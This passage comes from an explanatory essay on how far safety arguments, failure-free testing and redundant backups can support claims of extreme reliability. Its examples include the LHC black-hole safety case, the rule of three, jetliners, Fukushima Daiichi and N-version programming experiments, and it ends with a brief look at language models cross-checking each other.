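a fifth of what it was. The modest argument has done far more than another three zeros on the main claim.

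Developers of advanced AI systems have the same choice when they write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts the claim that a system poses no cyber-risk with the more modest claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. A developer may be able to argue for the more modest claim with more confidence.

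### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, accelerates protons and smashes them together. Before it started in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

Physicists had given reasons why this couldn't happen, but the reasons kept changing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017), by a legal scholar critical of CERN, describes the changes. In 1999 physicists assured people that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energies needed to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. In 2003 a CERN group concluded that such black holes would be harmless because they would quickly evaporate by *Hawking radiation*, a process in which black holes lose energy by giving off particles. The next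 year a pioneer of the theory questioned whether black holes do evaporate.

This meant the safety argument could fail if the theory was wrong. CERN's next safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), notes that physicists broadly agree Hawking radiation is real, but that no experiment has been sensitive enough to find direct evidence of it. Johnson adds that the LHC itself might have supplied that evidence, so the safety argument relied on an effect that the experiment could test.

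A second argument relies on observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth throughout its history, some with far more energy than an LHC collision. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, and it has survived them. This is equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times.

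This argument had a gap too. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth. In the LHC two protons collide head-on, so a black hole they created could be slow enough to stay. Electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth even at high speed, but neutral ones might not.

To close the gap, the physicists Giddings and Mangano studied white dwarfs and neutron stars in 2008, because these stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. They found that under some theories, a black hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth within its natural lifetime. Under the others, black holes created by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers have observed very old ones.

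The second line of argument helps because it relies on the ages of stars, which would not change if we were wrong about Hawking radiation. Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, but the 2008 report still uses it and adds arguments that would work without it. The LHC could be dangerous only if several of these arguments failed together.

The arguments are not wholly independent, since the calculations about stars also need a theory of how black holes grow. But one connection between them strengthens the case. According to Ellis and colleagues, the process that would neutralise a charged black hole depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, black holes would probably keep their charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and done no harm.

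There were also reasons to doubt the review process. In an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson says that all five members of the group behind the 2008 report came from CERN's theory division, though a later version of the report lists one of them at a Russian institute. Colleagues can share blind spots, and reviewers can miss simple errors. A magnet built for the LHC blew apart during a test in 2007 because its designers, and then four engineering reviews, had missed what the head of the laboratory that built it called "some very simple balance of forces".

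Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC". Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of the safety work and thought the combined arguments were much stronger than any single one, but they did not treat the report as conclusive. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. The second term of the formula would then have to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

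They were right that someone should supply that argument, but it may be easier to find than they suggest. An important flaw had already turned up in the safety case for RHIC. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth, so any observer would see a surviving one even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and fixed this in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw revealed no danger.

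Even if the safety report is flawed, a disaster at the LHC would also require the collider to make black holes that last and grow quickly. A commenter on Alexander's post points out that the speculative physics that allows the LHC to make black holes also predicts that they evaporate. If that physics is wrong, the LHC most likely can't make black holes. This rough argument suggests that the chance of disaster if the report is flawed is well below 0.15%.

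### Objections

Doubt about the analysis should raise the estimate of a very small risk. If the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true figure can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it can be higher by almost one. Errors in the two directions could cancel out if the calculated risk were 50%. Alexander adds that a strong argument moves people away from what they would have believed without it, so doubt about the argument should move them part of the way back. Someone who knows only a valve's type might expect it to fail once in 100 demands, and should return to that estimate if the report is worthless.

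Lotteries are an exception consistent with this reasoning. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The organisers may have rigged it, but Alexander sees no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so that possibility doesn't change Bob's chance.

Another objection is that nobody can estimate the second term. Ord and colleagues largely concede this, saying we have very little idea of the chance of disaster if the LHC report is flawed. But leaving the term out sets it at zero, which is almost certainly the worst estimate available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the *Challenger* space shuttle and AI, notes that risk managers often have to base rough probabilities on experts' judgements, and that doing nothing is also one of their options.

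It also helps to work backwards, as Ord and colleagues did with the 0.15%. If the plant can accept one failure in 10,000 demands and the assessor sees a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, the valve must fail no more than about once in 500 demands when it is wrong. She may not know the exact failure rate in that case, but she can ask whether anyone has evidence that it is that low.

*Advancing Certainty*, a post by the blogger komponisto, makes a stronger version of this objection. It argues that doubt about a model needs a reason, as any belief does, and that "science has been wrong before" is not enough. We should instead find out why Kelvin was wrong, fix that kind of mistake and then trust the improved calculation. This is good advice about mistakes people already understand, and an assessor who has checked every unit in the valve report should lower her estimate of the chance of a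 units error. But Kelvin's mistake came from physics that nobody had discovered. Alexander replies that we should compare ourselves with earlier scientists who also knew their predecessors' mistakes and planned not to repeat them, some of whom were still wrong. A track record of errors is a reason for doubt, though it should count for less as specific checks accumulate.

Some readers will worry that the doubt never ends, since the argument about the argument could be wrong as well. Ord and colleagues apply this to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take risk reports at face value. The one in a billion from their example then becomes

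0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still 100 times the report's figure. Severe doubt about their method changes its answer by only a factor of ten, and milder doubt changes it less.

People can also reduce the doubt, though never to zero. If one argument has a 5% chance of being flawed and an independent one has a 10% chance, the chance that both are flawed is 0.5%. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wanted people whose job was to look for flaws in the case for safety, and Ord and colleagues also recommend a team of devil's advocates. The work can stop when the remaining doubt, multiplied by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is small enough for what is at stake.

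The last objection is that this reasoning could make any far-fetched fear look serious. Nobody can rule out every error in the argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should drop one. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

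The formula doesn't support such fears, because it doesn't specify how likely the disaster is if the reassuring argument fails. Commenters on *Advancing Certainty* made the same point about lottery tickets. The possibility that you miscalculated the odds is no reason to value a ticket as if it had won. If your calculation is wrong, you should fall back on what lottery tickets are usually worth, which is less than they cost. Likewise, if the argument that a valve will work is wrong, you should fall back on how valves of that type usually perform, knowing that some of them stick.

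## What failure-free tests and service can show

The valve's owner can point to a log of 1,000 tests with no failures, even if an assessor doubts the report on the valve. This evidence doesn't depend on a theory of how seals and springs behave. It supports a definite upper limit on how often the valve fails, but that limit is higher than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose again that the valve fails with probability *p* on each demand, independently of the others, so the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean log would be very unlikely. Statisticians therefore set the 95% upper bound at the value of *p* that would give a clean log only a 5% chance:

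(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. For the valve, the bound is 3/1,000, or about one failure in 333 demands. The owner can't claim a failure probability as low as one in 1,000 demands with much confidence, because a valve with that probability would pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time.

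For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the log contains one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, still at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| fails at most once in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| at most once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| at most once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
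| at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |
| cannot fail | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

At one test a day, 30,000 tests take 82 years. A single machine would take about 342,000 years to run for three billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the same figures for a billion hours from guidance in IEC 61508.

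Testing works well for more modest claims. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on how the software had been written and analysed. Engineers ran extensive, realistic tests only after the reactor had been licensed, and the results supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

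### The chance of another clean run

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but people often want to know how likely the valve is to keep working. Bayes' rule can answer that, but it requires an opinion about the failure rate before the tests start. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the answer for an observer with no prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible.

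A machine with failure rate λ survives *t*₀ hours with probability e^(−λ*t*₀). After a clean run of *t*₀ hours, the observer therefore weights each possible rate in proportion to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all these rates gives

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. The observer would have to watch a machine run for a billion hours without failing to give it an even chance of running for another billion.

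There is a similar formula for demands. If every success rate between zero and one is equally plausible at the start, then after *n* successes in *n* trials the expected success rate is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

For the valve this is 1,001/1,002, so its chance of failing on the next demand is about one in 1,000. That is lower than the 3/1,000 from the rule of three because it averages over all the possible valves, while the rule of three gives a cautious limit. The chance that the valve passes all of its next 1,000 tests is 1,001/2,001, again about one half.

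Littlewood and Strigini apply this formula to methods of building software. Suppose a company has used one method to build ten systems, and all of them were as reliable as required. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is 11/12. The remaining one in twelve chance that it falls short is far too high if the system has to be extremely reliable.

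Real observers are never this ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting point is rather unrealistic. They therefore also consider an observer who sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. In their example, she must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test added only about four percentage points.

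This is fine if she has good grounds for her opinion, such as long service records for the same model. But if she got it from the brochure, 1,000 hours of testing have done little to correct it.

### Finding faults and testing faster

At about the same time, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

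But engineers usually fix the faults they find, then use a statistical model to predict how reliable the improved program is. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, and on less than 0.1% after five more. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults in all to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

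The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

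Speeding up the tests can save much time, particularly for safeguards that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take on average if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years, because each test stands for a whole day of use. They warn that a tenth of a second is optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check each answer.

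Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing on emulators, which are programs that imitate the real machine. The main doubt is then whether the emulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. If there is a 2% chance that the checking program accepts wrong answers, ten million clean runs do not reduce that chance.

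They also say they never set a limit on how strong a reliability claim can be, though other writers often cite them as having shown that nobody can support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How strong a claim someone can support depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing is feasible.

### When a clean record counts

The rule of three works only if the tests resemble real demands. Strictly, each kind of demand should come up in testing as often as it does in use. The valve's 1,000 tests don't meet this condition if the technicians turned the gas off each time. The tester must also recognise every failure, including a valve that closes too slowly.

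The system must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor say that testing has to start again after any change to the software, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. This also applies after a failure. A program that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure is in a much better position than one that failed ten times in that period and had all ten faults fixed. Neither has a known fault, but the second probably has more undiscovered ones.

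Daniels and Tudor raise the more basic objection that the chance of failure is seldom the same each time a program runs. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. For the same reason, they argue that running a million copies for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. A fault that takes two hours to develop would never appear in the one-hour runs.

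They conclude that this way of modelling software failures is fundamentally flawed, except in special cases such as a simple interlock that keeps no memory of past events. This seems too strong. The leap-day program fails because the test period left out a kind of day that real use includes, and the conditions already cover that. A shutdown computer that starts afresh on each demand is also fairly close to their exception. Their examples do show how easily a tester can miss a difference between testing and real use, so 3/1,000 may be too optimistic for the valve.

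### How service lowers the worst case

Evidence from design and testing gives some confidence in most new systems before they enter service, though the argument based on that evidence may be wrong. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for combining this initial confidence with a record of safe operation. The assessor needs to state only one opinion, such as "I am 80% confident that this aircraft type has an accident on at most one flight in 100,000." The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that opinion.

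Bishop and colleagues prove that this view is quite simple. It puts 80% of the probability on an accident rate of exactly one in 100,000, the worst value the claim allows, and the other 20% on a single higher rate. If *y* is the claimed rate, *z* is the higher one and *n* is the number of accident-free flights, the chance of an accident on the next flight is at most

[0.8 × *y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ + 0.2 × *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ] ÷ [0.8 × (1 − *y*)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − *z*)ⁿ],

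with *z* chosen to make the result as large as possible.

Before the first flight, the worst possibility is an aircraft that is certain to crash. After 1,000 safe flights that is impossible, and an aircraft that crashes on one flight in ten is hardly more believable. The most worrying possibility is now an aircraft that crashes about once in 1,000 flights, because it is bad enough to matter and could still have got through 1,000 flights by luck. For this case, the formula gives these bounds:

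| Accident-free flights | Worst-case chance of an accident on the next flight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | about 1 in 125 |
| 100 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 92,000 |

The fourth row is the example that Bishop and colleagues published in 2024. The bound falls quickly at first, then levels off as it approaches one in 100,000. It never goes below that, because the assessor did not say how likely a lower rate was. If she also gives some chance, however small, that the system has no faults, enough safe service can bring the estimate as close to zero as she likes. Allowing for that chance might be reasonable for a very simple design that its builders may have got completely right.

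The method is useful because an assessor can rarely describe her full opinion but may be able to defend one figure. It depends on that figure and assumes that future flights are like past ones. Each bound applies only to the next flight. Bishop and colleagues warn against using such a bound to calculate the chance of surviving a long series of demands, because the most pessimistic view for one question isn't the most pessimistic for another.

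Using flights to lower the bound also raises an ethical problem, because those flights carry passengers. This is a good reason to start with a few aircraft and watch them closely, which Bishop and colleagues describe as existing practice. Engineers can also learn from near misses before an accident happens.

### Why jetliners don't crash more often

The arithmetic suggests that nobody could know in advance that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, yet jetliners seem to be that reliable. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) calls this the aviation paradox. Downer accepts that jetliners achieve near-perfect reliability, but argues that it ought to be unachievable because tests and models never match the world exactly.

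In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an article for general readers, Downer infers from accident rates that jetliners' critical systems average more than a billion hours between failures. He explains that to make a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate whatever might go wrong in that time. Each tenfold increase in that time brings in rarer events, making it more likely that nobody thought to test for one of them.

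The record for software is also impressive. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly thirty years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software written to the industry's main standard, DO-178B, failed to meet its specification. They think this makes the position less unsatisfactory than Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993. But their count leaves out accidents in which the software met a dangerous specification, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The record is also consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's argument, which was that nobody would know a system was this reliable until after a great deal of use, not that such reliability was impossible. The industry learned how reliable its software was through that kind of use.

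Downer's explanation is that the industry learned from experience. Engineers measured and calculated everything they could, then studied crashes and near misses to find what their tests hadn't shown. This took decades, and it worked only because manufacturers kept their designs much the same. They delayed or abandoned promising new materials and technologies, so most of what they learned from one aircraft still applied to the next. Keeping designs similar was expensive, and regulators couldn't fully enforce it. For example, they can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but no rule can define exactly what counts as light.

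*Rational Accidents* argues that these practices are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people believe, and that understanding why jetliners don't crash should make us doubt other systems called ultra-reliable. Nuclear reactors, which the book also discusses, are at a disadvantage on Downer's account of aviation because there are far fewer of them than jetliners. Daniels and Tudor put the world's fleet at about 27,000 commercial jets, which would accumulate three billion hours in 37 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. Four hundred reactors running day and night would need more than 850 years to accumulate as many hours, and they are not all of one design.

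A target of one severe accident per 100,000 years of operation is stricter than it sounds, at about one per billion hours. Jetliner makers learned a great deal from crashes. A reactor industry could not reach its target that way, because it would first have to go through a series of severe accidents, which few countries would accept.

Reactor operators can learn from near misses as well as accidents, and near misses are much more common. A reactor's safety also depends partly on safeguards that rarely have to act and that engineers can test separately, as they did at Sizewell B. If the design doesn't require any single device to be nearly perfect, realistic tests can support much of the safety argument.

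But requirements aren't always that modest. Littlewood and Strigini note that a reactor proposed for Britain in 2011 needed a protection system that would fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's protection system as a whole. By the rule of three, testing that claim directly would take three billion realistic demands.

Downer may also give too much credit to stable designs. Flying by computer was a large change for airliners, yet the software record remained good. Daniels and Tudor credit the industry's standard for writing and checking software, which other industries could copy. The record can't separate these explanations, because aviation had the strict standard, long experience and cautious designs all at once. If Downer is even partly right, a company that copies only the standard shouldn't expect the same result.

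### Driverless cars

Fatal accidents are much more common on the roads than in the air, so driverless cars have an easier target. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. This figure follows from the rule of three, since the US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles.

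Driving about 275 million miles looked like a serious obstacle in 2016, because a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do it. It is much less of an obstacle for a commercial taxi service. Three thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover the distance in under two years.

Readers of a mileage total published in 2026 therefore need to know how many deaths it includes. The requirement is 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one, and about 580 million with two. The count has to include deaths that were another driver's fault, because the figure for human drivers includes them too.

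The national figure may also be the wrong comparison. It includes icy country roads and drunk drivers in old cars, while a taxi company can choose a few sunny cities and keep its cars off the road in bad weather. A fleet with a death rate below the national average may therefore be no safer than the people who drive on the same streets.

If a company updates its software every few weeks, its total mileage mixes many versions. Strictly, only the miles since the last change count toward the current version. The company can include earlier miles if it has good evidence that the changes did no harm, but its claim then depends on that evidence as well as on the mileage.

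Mileage can show much more about ordinary crashes, because they happen far more often. Suppose people driving on the same streets injure someone once per million miles. A driverless fleet that was no safer would injure about 100 people in 100 million miles, which is well under half the distance in the RAND estimate. If it injured only 30, that would be strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries, because luck would be very unlikely to produce so large a difference. But the cars might still have a rare fault that kills, such as failing to recognise a certain kind of lorry at high speed.

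## Backups and the assumption of independence

Showing that a safeguard fails no more than once in a million demands takes three million realistic demands without a failure, by the rule of three. Owners can rarely run that many tests, so they often add a backup instead. If the plant's valve fails once in 1,000 demands, the owner can fit another valve of the same quality in the same pipe, so that the gas stops if either one closes. He then multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 and claims that both will fail only once in a million demands.

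*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea of planned backups to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a reliable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Engineers soon noticed that multiplying the backups' failure probabilities also let them claim far higher reliability than any laboratory test could show, and they have argued this way for decades.

### What the multiplication assumes

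The chance that both valves fail on the same demand is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

The owner used 1/1,000 for the last factor, which is how often the second valve fails on demands in general. This is correct only if the two failures are *independent*, meaning that the failure of one valve doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. But whatever made the first valve stick may also affect the second. The gas may be wet, or a mechanic may have fitted the wrong seals to both valves last month. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when both valves fail for the same reason.

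Suppose each valve fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and 5% of those failures come from a cause that disables both valves. The probability that a shared cause disables both on a given demand is then 5 × 10⁻⁵. Each valve also fails independently on 0.95 in 1,000 demands, and the probability that both do so on the same demand is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly one failure in 20,000 demands, which is about fifty times the owner's figure.

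| Share of each valve's failures that have a common cause | How often both valves fail |
|---|---|
| none | once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | about once in 500,000 |
| 1% | about once in 91,000 |
| 5% | about once in 20,000 |
| 10% | about once in 9,900 |
| all | once in 1,000 |

If even 0.1% of a valve's failures come from a cause that disables both valves, the risk of losing both is double what it would be if they failed independently. If the share is 5%, adding a third valve exposed to the same cause would lower the total risk by less than 2%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

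This share is hard to measure because the only evidence about it comes from occasions when at least one valve has failed, and good valves rarely fail. The owner could test the two valves together as a single system, but showing that they fail together no more than once in a million demands would take the same three million tests he was trying to avoid. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs that must be extremely reliable fail independently, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for anyone to treat it as an axiom.

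### Engines, hydraulics and fuel

In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean. Downer explains that a 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and that the industry thought a failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of such a failure as a faulty instrument. The aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the cloud.

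The people aboard a DC-10 were less lucky in 1989. The plane had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, each with its own pumps and fluid. When the tail engine exploded, shrapnel cut all three. The industry had considered losing all three impossible too, so it had not trained crews for it.

Backups can also fail together because of the mechanism that chooses between them. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 with plenty of fuel on board. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the "healthiest" of them sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one ranked healthiest could not send anything. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed.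 The aircraft landed safely at Amsterdam.

### Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most reactors need electricity to carry that heat away. The Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast could draw power from the grid through several lines. Each reactor also had at least two emergency diesel generators in case those lines failed, and batteries could run the instruments and some of the cooling equipment for a few hours. Seawater cooled most of the diesels, but the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had added some that were cooled by air.

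On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as designed. About fifty minutes later a tsunami arrived. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 is ten metres above sea level, and the water rose to about fourteen or fifteen metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore and flooded the basements, which held most of the diesels and the switchboards that distributed their power. Two air-cooled diesels survived but were useless because the flood had disabled their switchboards. Reactors 1, 2 and 4 lost their batteries as well. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down. The operators saved reactors 5 and 6 using one air-cooled diesel at reactor 6 that kept running.

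The seven diesels available to reactors 1 to 4 all depended on the sea staying below ten metres, so their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each diesel failed once in 100 demands, all seven would fail together once in 100 trillion. The loss of the grid was not independent either, because the earthquake that cut the power lines also caused the tsunami.

TEPCO's official estimate of the highest tsunami was about three metres when the government licensed the plant and about six by 2011. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could exceed fifteen metres, but managers asked for further study and did not build new defences. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also found that in the 1990s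 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power because it considered one improbable, and had then asked the power companies to write the justification.

In its 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency partly blamed the Fukushima Daiichi accident on a widespread belief in Japan that its nuclear plants were so safe that such an accident was unthinkable. The plant's power supplies were independent enough to cope with a broken generator or a fallen power line, but people wrongly assumed they would also be independent in a flood.

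### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Moving one of the generators uphill could have protected it from the flood, but distance doesn't protect backups from a design fault they share. The Ariane 5 rocket ran the same guidance software on two computers, and both shut down when the software reached a number too large for it to handle.

*N-version programming* is an attempt to solve this problem. Several people or teams write programs for the same job without consulting each other, and the system runs them all and acts on the majority's answer. If the programs failed independently, a few programs of ordinary reliability could form an extremely reliable system. Some supporters hoped that such systems would also need less testing.

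*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

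Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and even the worst failed on only about 1%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 126 times their individual failure rates would imply if they had failed independently. Under independence, three or more programs would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million cases. They did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

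Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved both universities, so the students could not just have copied from their neighbours. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one California program failed in all the same cases. About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees.

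Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said the programming process had been casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow much variety. They also said their own, more disciplined experiments had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The 200 cases only determined whether a program could enter the experiment, and the students had done their own testing first. Their specification was short because it gave no advice on how to write the program, while the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and so left less room for variety. Most importantly, the UCLA group had counted identical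 faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look quite different. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from another experiment for independence and also had to reject it.

This reply is convincing on the main point, though the critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code cannot represent the whole industry. Knight and Leveson agreed that their result might not extend to other programs, but noted that their most experienced real-time programmer had made several of the same mistakes as the others. In a follow-up study of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably not have prevented many of the shared failures.

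The experiment also showed that backups help. A single program failed on average once in about 1,400 cases, while three programs voting together failed once in 25,000, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed roughly once in a million cases. Littlewood and Rushby add that Airbus flight controls, which use deliberately different programs, have had extensive service with apparently no critical failure where they had this protection. A second program is often worth having, but squaring the first program's failure rate doesn't show how much it helps.

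### Why people who never met make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that the system will meet, the chance that both fail is

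average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the figure that multiplication gives. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs nearly always differ in difficulty, so two programs chosen at random will on average fail together more often than multiplication implies, even if their programmers never met.

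For example, suppose that 99% of demands are easy and every programmer handles them correctly, while 1% are hard and one programmer in ten gets each of them wrong. The average program fails once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail once in a million demands. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

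Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they assumed a pattern they thought reasonable, in which only a tenth of programs failed on even the hardest inputs. In this model, five programs voting together failed about a hundred times less often than one program. Assuming independence would have predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Reducing the failure probability below one in a billion required 17 programs, instead of the five that would have been enough if failures were independent.

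They also showed that adding voters can make a system worse. If 60% of programmers get some input wrong, a larger group is more likely to have a majority for the wrong answer.

One way to use this theory is to look for methods with different weaknesses. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together less often than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict. Nuclear engineers aim for something similar when they make one shutdown channel respond to temperature and another to pressure. But they need evidence that the weaknesses differ, and having different people build the channels doesn't show that they do.

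### Language models that check each other

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N-version programming was once too expensive for most uses, but people have begun to try it again because language models can write programs cheaply. People also ask several models the same question and take the most common answer. Both practices rely on different models making different mistakes.

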